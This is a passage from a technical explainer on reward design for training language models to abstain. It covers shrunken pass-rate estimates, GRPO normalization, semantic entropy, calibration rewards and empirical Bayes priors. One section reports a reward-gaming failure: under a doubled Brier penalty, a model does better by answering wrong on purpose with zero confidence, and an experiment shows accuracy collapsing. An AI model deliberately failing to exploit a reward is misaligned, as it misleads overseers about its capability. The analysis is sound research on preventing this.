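AbstentionBench also tests something different from what the adjustment is meant to do. Its unanswerable questions have no correct answer for any model, while 1 − 2p depends on how often this particular model is right.

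### The number of attempts sets the noise

When seven of the eight responses in a group are abstentions, only one attempt is left for estimating the pass rate. If that attempt fails, TIAR's estimate is 0 and its adjustment is +1, the same as after seven failures in seven attempts.

A beta prior would distinguish these cases. The table uses one with a mean of 0.6 and a strength of 3. The shrunken adjustments are calculated rather than measured, since no published experiment appears to compare raw and shrunken pass rates in an abstention reward.

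| Attempts | Correct | Raw adjustment | λ | Shrunken adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.00 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.75 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | +1.00 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.33 | 0.50 | +0.07 |
| 7 | 0 | +1.00 | 0.30 | +0.64 |

The raw adjustment can give abstentions a large bonus because of one unlucky answer. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.8, the correct adjustment is −0.6. In a group with one attempt and seven abstentions, the attempt fails 20% of the time. GRPO then gives each abstention an advantage of +0.38, and TIAR's adjustment of +1 raises it to +1.38. The other 80% of the time, the adjustment is −1, so it is correct on average. But the errors cancel only over many visits to the prompt, and TIAR's training run covered its questions only about twice.

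Shrinkage makes the opposite error on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 0.1, the correct adjustment is +0.8, but the shrunken one averages +0.05 with one attempt and +0.30 with three. At a pass rate of 0.3, the correct adjustment is +0.4, but the shrunken one averages −0.05 with one attempt, which discourages abstaining. Keeping the prompt's earlier attempts would reduce this bias.

These figures overstate the damage, because TruthRL's reward still pushes in the right direction. If there were always one other attempt in the group, the reward and the shrunken adjustment together would favor abstaining below a pass rate of 0.44 instead of 0.5 (ignoring division by the standard deviation). On prompts well below the threshold, training would still push the model toward abstaining, but more weakly.

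A trainer can remove this remaining bias by setting the prior mean equal to the abstention threshold. The shrunken abstention value is then the raw value multiplied by n/(n + κ), where n is the number of attempts and κ is the prior strength. With a threshold of 0.5 and κ = 3, one failure gives +0.25, one success in three attempts gives +0.17, and no attempts give zero. Having few attempts shrinks the value toward zero but never changes its sign. The drawback is that the trainer no longer uses other prompts to estimate typical difficulty.

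### The closest published test

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior of this kind to train models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It starts with a uniform prior on the pass rate, updates it with the attempts in the group, and calculates the probability q that the pass rate is below 0.5. The reward for abstaining is 0.5 × (2q − 1). After one failed attempt, q is 0.75 and the reward is +0.25. The reward is +0.19 after one success in three attempts, and zero if the group has no attempts.

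CalibraRL also makes the rewards for answers depend on the model's confidence, so comparisons with TruthRL don't isolate the prior. A better comparison replaces only the abstention reward with a fixed zero. Averaged over three sets of questions, the results in percent were:

| Model and abstention reward | Accuracy when answering | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, from the posterior | 68.7 | 21.8 |
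| Llama3-8B, fixed at zero | 67.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from the posterior | 65.2 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed at zero | 64.5 | 20.3 |

The posterior makes the models somewhat more accurate when they answer, but it barely changes the balance of right and wrong answers. All the runs used one random seed, so these gains are uncertain.

The experiment also provides little evidence about shrinkage. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the raw success rate or another prior. They used groups of 32, so the prior had a weight of only 0.09 in a group with 20 attempts. Increasing the group size from 4 to 32 raised accuracy among answered questions by 5 to 11 points, but larger groups improve the ordinary advantages as well as the estimate. The most useful missing experiment would compare the raw rate, a uniform prior and a prior fitted to other prompts, using groups of 4 or 8 and several seeds.

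### Abstaining removes the evidence against it

Each update that makes abstaining more likely also reduces the number of attempts at the next visit. With eight rollouts:

| Probability of abstaining | Average number of attempts | Groups with no attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 92% |

Suppose a few early failures push the model toward abstaining on a prompt that it later becomes able to solve through training on other prompts. If its abstention probability is 0.99, it will attempt the prompt about once in 100 rollouts, so training will rarely produce evidence that it can now succeed. After ten steps in Che and colleagues' experiment, the model could answer the questions, but at its median answer probability of 0.008, only 6% of groups of eight rollouts would contain an attempt.

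The fewer attempts a group contains, the more its estimate depends on the prior. With a prior mean of 0.6, the estimated adjustment for a group with no attempts is −0.20. Applying this adjustment to every abstention would encourage the model to try again, which would produce new evidence but also wrong answers on prompts it should decline. A prior mean below 0.5 would instead reward abstention without any evidence from the prompt.

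Some methods judge a prompt by whether any rollout succeeded, and these depend on the number of attempts in another way. Gao and colleagues reward abstaining with +1 if the group contains no correct answer and −1 if it contains at least one. *REIN* (2026) also treats one correct rollout as enough to mark a prompt as answerable. More attempts give the model more chances to succeed, so the threshold under Gao and colleagues' reward moves. With eight rollouts and a group-mean baseline, and without division by the standard deviation, that reward favors abstaining below these pass rates:

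| Attempts among the other seven rollouts | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

As the model abstains more, the reward therefore favors abstaining on easier prompts too, although nothing about the prompts has changed.

The pass rate can be misleading even with many attempts if the model chooses well when to answer. Suppose a reasoning model finds a convincing solution in half of its rollouts and abstains in the rest. Its answers are right 90% of the time, but it would be right only 10% of the time if forced to answer in the rollouts where it abstained. Every abstention is then correct, with a value of +0.8. TIAR uses the pass rate of 0.9 and adjusts each abstention by −0.8, which penalizes a good decision. TruthRL's fixed reward avoids this problem because it scores each choice by its outcome.

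### Where the missing attempts can come from

The trainer can add a few forced attempts, which are rollouts with an instruction that the model must answer. Che and colleagues used forced answers to show that their collapsed model was still capable. Two forced attempts for each of 32 prompts would add 64 rollouts to a batch of 1,024, or about 6%. The trainer should use them for the estimate but leave them out of the policy update, because the added instruction changes the prompt. Forced attempts also measure something slightly different from voluntary ones, since they include the cases in which the model would have abstained, which is an advantage when judging whether abstention is worthwhile.

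**Stored pass rates.** The trainer can measure each prompt before the model learns to abstain. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, do this for models that search Wikipedia. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns

1 − q^γ

where q is the stored pass rate, which they raise to at least 0.05. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, abstaining pays below a pass rate of 0.5. With γ = 0.2, their preferred setting, it pays only below about 0.25. A further correction lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than the stored rates predict.

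The stored rates worked better than a fixed reward in this setting. After supervised training on example searches, a model with γ = 0.2 answered 52.9% of questions correctly and was right 66.2% of the time when it answered. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 gave 48.8% and 64.9%, respectively. When reinforcement learning started without those examples, a fixed reward of only 0.05 led the model to abstain on 99.9% of questions, compared with 24.6% for γ = 0.2.

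Abstaining leaves the stored rate in place, but the rate becomes outdated as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues' batch-wide correction can't fix this for individual prompts. Before training, they also removed questions that the model always solved or always failed, so their results don't show how the method handles the clearest cases for abstaining.

**Learning to answer first.** Gao and colleagues delay most of the abstention training. In the first stage, they use the right-or-wrong reward on part of the data, so a group from that part with only mistakes and abstentions produces no update. In the second stage, they use their abstention reward on all the data. On Natural Questions, Llama ended with 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong, a difference of 26.0 points, compared with 23.4 for TruthRL's reward. The delay reduces early collapse but doesn't supply new attempts once the model starts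 abstaining.

Forced attempts are the most direct remedy, and a stored rate can make them less frequent. The trainer can use the stored rate as the prior mean, give it the weight of a few attempts, and force new attempts when a prompt has produced fewer than about four attempts in recent visits. If forced attempts take too much compute, the fixed three-level reward is safer than a per-prompt adjustment based on one or two answers.

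## Other uncertainty signals from a small group

A group of rollouts contains more information than its success count. GRPO uses the spread of the rewards to scale its updates. Disagreement among the answers suggests that the model is uncertain, and the model can also output its confidence in each answer. Reward spread and answer disagreement are hard to estimate from a few rollouts, so shrinkage may help with both. Training the model to output its confidence doesn't require a per-prompt estimate.

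### The spread of the rewards

If k of G rollouts are correct, GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ = √(k(G − k))/G. With four rollouts, σ can only be 0, 0.43 or 0.50. A group with both correct and incorrect rollouts therefore has nearly the same σ whether the prompt's pass rate is 0.1 or 0.5, although the true standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.50.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) expresses the whole update for a group through σ. With right-or-wrong rewards, it is proportional to

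σ × (average gradient of correct responses − average gradient of wrong responses)

Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. Since σ hardly varies among mixed groups of four, removing the division barely changes the prompts' relative weights. In large groups, the division raises the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, relative to one at 0.5, by the 67% calculated earlier. With eight rollouts the increase is 25%, and with four it is only 5%. Removing the division does change the step size, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it can shrink advantages nearly threefold at a group size of eight.

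Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters more when rewards have more than two values. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that a rollout whose reward is even slightly higher than the rest gets the same advantage as a single correct answer among mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. In a group of four with three wrong answers, the fourth rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 whether it is correct or abstains. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would keep the correct answer's advantage twice as large as the abstention's.

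A third option is to shrink the pass rate to a value q and use √(q(1 − q)) as the spread. With a batch average of 0.6 and a prior worth four rollouts, the three divisors are:

| Correct out of 4 | Group's own spread | Batch spread | Spread from the shrunken pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

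The shrunken spread is never zero, so it is safe to divide by when the baseline is pooled. If every response in a group fails and the baseline is 0.30, each response gets an advantage of −0.65. But the batch spread is just as safe, and it doesn't depend on the prompt's own rewards.

No published experiment appears to test a shrunken spread. The closest method is *BNPO* (2025), which divides by a beta density evaluated at the prompt's success rate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), BNPO refits the density's two parameters to each batch by the method of moments. Setting both to 3/2 gives GRPO's divisor, up to a constant, and setting both to 1 gives no division. The batch therefore determines the divisor's shape, but BNPO still evaluates it at the raw success rate. Until someone shows a benefit from shrinking that rate, a trainer can skip the division,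 as Zeng and colleagues do, or use the batch spread.

### Disagreement among the answers

If a model gives a different answer each time, it is probably guessing. To measure this, a trainer first sorts the responses into semantic clusters, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The usual test is whether each answer implies the other, which a small language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then share a cluster. If the model gives meaning j with probability θⱼ, the semantic entropy is

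H = −Σ θⱼ ln θⱼ

This is zero if every answer has the same meaning and ln K if K meanings are equally likely.

The simplest estimate replaces each θⱼ with the observed share of answers, fⱼ. This "plug-in" estimate is too low on average, because a small group misses some meanings and chance makes the shares more uneven than the true probabilities. Suppose four meanings are equally likely, so the true entropy is ln 4 = 1.39. With four rollouts, the possible results are:

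| Answers in the group | Probability | Plug-in entropy | James–Stein entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Three the same, one different | 19% | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Two pairs | 14% | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| One pair, two others | 56% | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| All different | 9% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 0.92 | 1.30 |

The plug-in estimate can never exceed the true value here, and it reaches it only 9% of the time.

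In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found the same shortfall in real models when they compared estimates from 10 responses with a reference from 100. On biomedical questions, the plug-in estimate's mean squared error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across five models, and a correction for unseen meanings cut it to between 0.69 and 0.83. Clustering mistakes can instead raise the entropy estimate by treating two wordings of one answer as different.

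### Shrinking the answer frequencies

The last column of the table uses the estimator that Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, developed for gene data. It pulls the observed shares toward equal shares of 1/K, then calculates the entropy. The shrinkage coefficient is

λ = (1 − Σfⱼ²) / [(G − 1) Σ(1/K − fⱼ)²]

with a cap at 1. As in the James–Stein formula for pass rates, this divides an estimate of the sampling noise by the observed distance from the target. With three matching answers and one other, the shares are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and λ is 1/3. The shares become 0.58, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.08, which raises the entropy from 0.56 to 1.08. Pooling here is across the possible answers to one prompt, so it takes nothing from other prompts.

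The formula requires K, the number of possible meanings, which is unknown for most open questions. If only two meanings exist and are equally likely, the true entropy is 0.69. Setting K to four then gives an average estimate of 1.04, which is further from the true value than the plug-in average of 0.54. The correction also leaves the estimate unchanged when all answers in a group are identical, because the estimated noise is zero and so λ is zero.

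Hausser and Strimmer compared their estimator with eight others on simulated data with 1,000 categories and 10 to 10,000 samples. It was among the best three, even when half the categories could never occur. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, got weaker results with it at ten samples. With 2 to 10 equally likely categories, its typical error was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for the plug-in estimate. With 20 to 50 categories, its error was 1.35 and the plug-in estimate's was 1.39, while McCabe and Huang's own method, which estimates the total probability of unseen categories, had an error of 0.49.

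In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) use a Bayesian method to estimate entropy. They start with a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories and acts like a few imaginary answers for each meaning. They then add the observed counts and average the entropy over the probabilities that remain plausible. With four possible meanings and one imaginary answer for each, four identical answers give an entropy of 0.92 instead of zero.

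Ciosek and colleagues also make this estimate more realistic by learning from 200 training prompts how many meanings are typical, and by using the probability the model assigned to each response. If the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9, so even one response can show that the entropy is low.

They tested how well entropy separates wrong answers from right ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Across three models and four datasets, the Bayesian estimate's AUROC was higher than the plug-in estimate's by an average of 0.071 with two responses, but only 0.016 with five. Their method can also keep sampling until the entropy estimate is precise enough, so uncertain prompts get more responses.

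The choice of correction seems to matter little for ranking prompts. McCabe and Huang found that five corrected entropy estimators, including James–Stein, beat the plug-in estimate at detecting wrong answers but differed from one another by at most 0.00055 in AUROC. An error that affects all prompts similarly doesn't change their order. Accuracy matters more if the trainer compares entropy with a fixed cutoff or compares prompts with different numbers of rollouts.

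Even when entropy is estimated without error, it measures whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every rollout has an entropy of zero and a pass rate of zero, while a question with many acceptable answers can have high entropy and a pass rate of one. The success count is therefore a more direct guide to abstention when a checker is available, and entropy is mainly useful for prompts without a known answer.

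### Rewarding agreement within the group

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses cluster sizes to judge each rollout separately. The model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", which counts as abstaining. With ten rollouts, "sure" earns a point if at least five answers, including the rollout's own, share its meaning, and "unsure" earns a point if fewer do. The paper adds a separate reward for correct answers. Without it, the model abstained on almost everything, because a rare wrong answer marked "unsure" still earned the point.

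Because every rollout contains an answer, abstaining doesn't remove the evidence about whether the model could have answered. The training questions came from a single dataset, Pararel. An and Xu scored each model on how well it answered what it originally knew and abstained on the rest, from 0 to 100:

| Model and test questions | Cluster reward | Entropy reward | Supervised training (R-Tuning) |
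|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Pararel | 74.3 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 70.8 | 65.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Pararel | 76.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 81.1 | 72.0 | 54.4 |

The cluster reward did best on the unfamiliar questions but not on the kind used in training. Llama's accuracy on Pararel also rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, so the model learned new answers as well as when to abstain.

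The reward's cutoff shifts with the group size because each rollout counts toward its own cluster. With ten rollouts, an answer needs four matches among the other nine. "Sure" therefore gets a higher average reward once the model gives that answer more than about 39% of the time. With four rollouts and a required cluster size of two, one match is enough and the cutoff falls to 21%. Requiring a majority of the other rollouts would put the cutoff at 50% in both cases.

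An and Xu also divide by the group's standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that when rewards depend on the group, this division can shift where training settles by up to 0.19 in probability. That result comes from a bonus for diverse answers, so the effect on a cluster reward could be larger or smaller.

### Training the model to state its confidence

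A scoring rule rewards a stated probability according to what actually happens. A proper scoring rule gives the highest average reward for stating the true probability. The Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, is one example. Mehul Damani and colleagues combined it with a reward for correctness in a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). If the model answers with confidence q, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² when correct and −q² when wrong. Its expected reward is

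p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

For a given pass rate p, this is highest at q = p. The maximum, p², rises with p, so the model also gains by answering more accurately.

The trainer never has to estimate p. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward changes at the rate 2(r − q) as q increases. Over many rollouts, this rate averages 2(p − q), which is zero only when the stated confidence q equals p. Each outcome is therefore an unbiased training signal, even with one rollout per prompt.

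Using a shrunken pass rate as the target would lose this property. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.2, a batch mean of 0.65 and λ = 0.4, the model would learn to state 0.38 on average. The trainer can still use a pooled baseline, because a baseline doesn't change which stated confidence gets the highest reward.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects these rewards to abstention thresholds. Suppose the model answers only when q is above a threshold t, earning 1 if correct and losing t/(1 − t) if wrong. Averaging this reward over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t), gives exactly the RLCR reward. One training run therefore covers every threshold, so a user can choose the threshold after training. The model also answers every prompt during training, so it keeps producing evidence about which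 prompts it can solve.

The balance between correctness and calibration matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest answer has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so the model does better by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues saw this with Qwen2.5-3B on questions from which they had removed some of the source documents. Accuracy, in percent, was:

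| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The RLCR reward barely reduced accuracy here, but reduced it by between 1.4 and 2.1 points on difficult maths problems. A variant that penalizes overconfidence more heavily lowered accuracy much more on those problems, from 53.1% to 33.1% on the easiest group.

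Dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using a logarithmic scoring rule and four rollouts per prompt. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. When most predictions are high, a negative outcome makes the rewards vary more, so the division weakens the penalty for overconfidence.

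In that experiment, all rollouts for a prompt share one outcome, whereas RLCR scores each answer separately. A calculation suggests that dividing by the standard deviation would still cause overconfidence. Suppose four correct answers have confidences of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82. Their rewards differ by less than 0.01, but the division gives the most confident answer an advantage of +1.73. In a mixed group, most of the standard deviation comes from the difference between right and wrong answers, so the division barely magnifies small differences in confidence. At a pass rate of 0.8, all four answers are correct in 41% of groups and all wrong in 0.2%, so the division pushes confidence above 0.8. Tan and colleagues trained without this division.

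The model still needs many rollouts to learn what confidence to state. If it states q = 0.4 on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, the signal 2(r − q) has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 25 rollouts reduces the standard error only to 0.2, which is as large as the mean signal. Checker mistakes add bias that more rollouts won't remove.

Training can average this noise over many prompts because the same parameters produce the confidence for all of them. This is also a form of pooling, but with no λ to adjust. If the model can't distinguish a hard prompt from the easier ones it resembles, its confidence will be too high on the hard one, even if it is accurate on average.

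## When pooling hides the prompts the model should decline

Shrinkage leads to the best available decision about each prompt, provided the prior (the assumed distribution of pass rates) is right. Under the basic reward scheme, answering earns (1 + c)p − c, which is linear in the pass rate p. Averaging it over the pass rates that remain plausible after the rollouts gives

(1 + c) × (posterior mean of p) − c

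The model should therefore answer when the posterior mean is above the threshold c/(1 + c), even if p is still very uncertain. If the prior is correct, no other rule using the same rollouts has a higher expected reward. Some decisions will still be wrong because four or eight rollouts give limited information about p, and changing the amount of pooling can't fix those. The avoidable losses come from using a wrong prior, as the usual formulas do.

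### A batch with two kinds of prompt

Suppose 80% of the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 0.8, and 20% are hard, with a pass rate of 0.05. Each prompt gets four rollouts. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3, so the threshold for answering is a pass rate of 0.75. The model should answer every easy prompt, for an average reward of 0.2, and decline every hard one, because answering those would give an average reward of −2.8.

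The batch mean is 0.65, the between-prompt variance is 0.09 and the sampling variance is 0.034, so λ is 0.28. Linear shrinkage moves each success rate 28% of the way to 0.65. A trainer who knew the two groups would instead use Bayes' rule to find the probability that a prompt is easy after k successes:

P(easy) = 0.8 × 0.8^k × 0.2^(4−k) / [0.8 × 0.8^k × 0.2^(4−k) + 0.2 × 0.05^k × 0.95^(4−k)]

The exact posterior mean is then 0.05 + 0.75 × P(easy).

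| Successes out of 4 | Share of prompts | Linear estimate | P(easy) | Exact posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.18 | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.36 | 37% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.54 | 97.8% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.72 | 99.97% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.90 | >99.99% | 0.80 |

Two successes are strong evidence that a prompt is easy, because a hard prompt produces two or more only 1.4% of the time. The linear formula can't account for this. It turns the observed pass rate of 0.5 into an estimate between 0.5 and 0.65, although no prompt in the batch has a pass rate in that range.

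If the model follows each recommendation, the results are:

| Estimate | Answers after | Easy prompts declined | Average reward per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate (answering at exactly 0.75) | 3 or 4 successes | 18% | 0.131 |
| Linear shrinkage | 4 successes | 59% | 0.066 |
| Exact posterior mean | 2, 3 or 4 successes | 3% | 0.148 |
| True pass rate | – | 0% | 0.160 |

Linear shrinkage has 28% less squared error than the raw success rate but earns half as much reward. Here pooling makes the model too cautious, so it declines most of the prompts it should answer. A smaller λ doesn't help, because three successes out of four give a rate of 0.75, which is exactly the threshold, and any pull toward 0.65 puts the estimate below it.

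A beta prior has the same problem, because its posterior mean is also linear in the number of successes. With these moments, it gives exactly the linear estimates in the table. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) explains that linear shrinkage is the best rule when the prior is normal and its variance is known. This batch has two peaks, so a normal prior, which has only one, doesn't fit it.

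At a threshold of 0.5, the linear and exact estimates lead to the same decision after every result. At a threshold of 0.85, linear shrinkage errs in the other direction. Its estimate after four successes is 0.90, so the model answers, even though no prompt has a pass rate above 0.8.

Comparing the posterior mean with the threshold is right because a wrong decision loses more reward the further the pass rate is from the threshold. Ginestet (2011), in *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology*, instead sorts areas by whether their disease risk is above a threshold and counts every mistake equally, so the best estimate is the posterior median. The two rules can disagree. With c = 1/3, the threshold is 0.25. After one success, the posterior mean of 0.33 is above the threshold, but the median of 0.05 is below it because the prompt is probably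 hard. Answering still earns 0.11 on average, because the reward from the 37% chance of an easy prompt outweighs the small penalty for a mistake.

### A prior that is too narrow

A prior that makes prompts look too similar causes the error in this section's title. Suppose a trainer uses a beta prior with a mean of 0.6 and a strength of 11, perhaps fitted to an earlier and more uniform set of prompts. One success in four then gives

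(1 + 11 × 0.6)/(4 + 11) = 0.51

At a threshold of 0.5, the model answers a prompt that it failed three times out of four. If prompts really are as similar as the prior implies, answering is correct and earns 0.01 on average. In the batch with two groups, the exact estimate is 0.33 and answering loses 0.34 on average. This is over-shrinkage, where the prior pulls the estimate for an unusual prompt so far toward the pooled value that the model makes the wrong decision. With this prior mean, the model answers after one success in four attempts if the prior strength exceeds 10, and even after four failures if it exceeds 20.

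A fitted variance can cause over-shrinkage too. In the earlier batch, 127 prompts had a pass rate of 0.8, one had a pass rate of 0.1, and λ was 0.84. If all eight rollouts on the hard prompt failed, its linear estimate would be 0.67. A prior with 1/128 of its weight at 0.1 and the rest at 0.8 would give 0.10, because a prompt with a pass rate of 0.8 almost never fails eight times in a row. Both estimates pool information from the same 127 prompts, but the linear one makes the hard prompt look much easier than it is.

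This does not change the expected update when the estimate serves only as an independent baseline, but it matters when the estimate is used to set labels or abstention rewards, or to select prompts.

### Why counting estimates below the threshold misleads

Even with a correct prior, posterior means are less spread out than the true pass rates. On average over possible results,

variance of true values = variance of posterior means + average posterior variance

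In the two-group batch, this is 0.090 = 0.0805 + 0.0095. According to Ginestet, Thomas Louis proved in 1984 that posterior means are under-dispersed in the normal model, and Malay Ghosh extended the result to other distributions in 1992.

A trainer who counts the estimates below a threshold can therefore get the wrong number of prompts to decline. If the narrow beta prior is correct, about 9% of prompts have pass rates below 0.4, but the lowest possible estimate after four rollouts is 0.44, so the count at a threshold of 0.4 is zero. Answering every prompt is still the best decision the trainer can make at that threshold from four rollouts.

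The trainer should estimate the number of prompts below the threshold by adding up each prompt's posterior probability of being below it. In the two-group batch, this gives 20% of prompts on average, which is the true share. Counting the prompts whose exact posterior mean is below 0.75 gives 22%, and counting those whose linear estimate is below 0.75 gives 67%.

### Priors with more than one peak

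The most direct remedy is a prior that can represent separate groups. A mixture of two beta distributions has five numbers to fit: a mean and a strength for each group, and the share of prompts in one of them. The estimate is

P(group 1) × (k + κ₁m₁)/(G + κ₁) + P(group 2) × (k + κ₂m₂)/(G + κ₂)

where both probabilities take the prompt's result into account. The shrinkage is no longer a straight line, so two successes can move an estimate up to 0.78 while no successes leave it near zero.

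A nonparametric prior doesn't fix the number of groups or their shape. It is the distribution Q that makes the observed counts most probable, which means maximizing

Σ log ∫ P(kᵢ successes | p) dQ(p)

over all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. A simple way to compute it is:

1. Make a grid of possible pass rates, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, with equal weights.
2. For each prompt, use Bayes' rule to find the probability of every grid value given its successes.
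3. Average these probabilities over the prompts and use the averages as the new weights.
4. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

At that point the prior equals the average of the prompts' posteriors, a property Adusumilli and colleagues call self-consistency. The prior's weight below the threshold is therefore the estimated share of prompts below it.

Having many prompts can make up for having few rollouts of each. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives the example of a large set of coins, each tossed twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads both times and a quarter land tails both times, nearly all of them must be fair. The estimated probability of heads should therefore be near 0.5 even for a coin that landed heads twice.

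With very many prompts, four rollouts per prompt are just enough to identify the prior in the two-group batch. They determine the prior's first four moments, which fix the average of (p − 0.05)²(p − 0.8)², where p is a prompt's pass rate. That average is zero only if every pass rate is 0.05 or 0.8.

The posterior mean after four rollouts also depends on the fifth moment of the prior, which remains unknown for most batches. If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the posterior mean after two successes in four rollouts is 0.50, but other priors that fit the same counts equally well give values anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, whether the model answers depends on the assumed shape of the prior. A fifth rollout on a random sample of prompts provides an estimate of the fifth moment.

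Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, analyze how accurately this method recovers the whole distribution. They measure error as the average distance probability must move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With few trials per unit (G) and very many units, the error falls in proportion to 1/G, compared with 1/√G for the raw success rates. They also cite a proof that no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4G), however many units there are. For four rollouts that limit is 0.0625, but it applies to the least favorable distribution, and many others are easier to estimate.

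Probabilities of being above or below a threshold are harder to estimate than means. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) notes that the error in estimating one such probability shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of the sample size. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) finds logarithmic rates for posterior quantiles when the noise is normal. If the error falls as 1/log n, increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000 only halves it. A rule such as "label the prompt if there is less than a 10% chance that it is above the threshold" can therefore depend heavily on the assumed prior.

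A single training batch is also small. In the two-group example, a batch of 128 prompts would contain only about seven with exactly one success, so it is better to fit the prior to several recent batches. The decisions don't require an exact fit. If the two pass rates are right, answering after two successes is correct whenever easy prompts make up more than 55% of the batch. The pass rate of the easy group matters more. If it were 0.74 instead of 0.80, the model should decline every prompt. The easy prompts supply about 410 rollouts, so the standard error of their pass rate is about 0.02.

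### Separate pools

If the trainer can tell in advance which prompts are likely to be hard, it can pool them separately from the rest. With perfect labels, every easy prompt would get an estimate of 0.8 and every hard one 0.05, and all decisions would be right.

A formula from Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, shows why one pool serves these groups badly. They study how much weight a new experiment's estimate should give to an older, possibly biased one. The weight on the older result that minimizes squared error is

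own variance / (own variance + variance of the other estimate + bias²)

For a batch of 128 prompts, with the batch mean as the other estimate, this gives a weight of about 0.03 for a hard prompt and 0.63 for an easy one, both far from the common λ of 0.28.

Zhang, Ham and Jasin also propose a gate that borrows only when a test suggests the bias is small, much like V0.5's conflict test. Such a test doesn't have much power with four rollouts. A one-sided test at the 5% level would reject a pass rate of 0.65 after no successes in four, but not after one.

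Over-shrinkage returns when the labels are imperfect. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the prompts in each group correctly. Hard prompts then make up only 2.7% of the pool labeled easy. That pool looks uniform, so its λ rises to 0.73. If the model fails all four attempts at a hard prompt in that pool, the prompt gets an estimate of 0.57, compared with 0.18 in the combined batch. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would answer it.

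The trainer should also check whether a split is worthwhile, since smaller pools give noisier means and variances. *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) compares the distribution of results among similar cases with the distribution among all cases by taking their ratio. In a study of kidney function in 157 volunteers, the ratio was flat for people aged 55, which supported using the other 156 volunteers to improve the estimate for a 55-year-old. In the two-group batch, hard prompts have no successes about five times as often as prompts in general, which is a clear reason to separate them.

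### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris developed limited translation in two papers published in 1971 and 1972. It shrinks estimates as usual but never moves any of them by more than a fixed distance D. If r is the prompt's success rate and M is the pooled value, the estimate is

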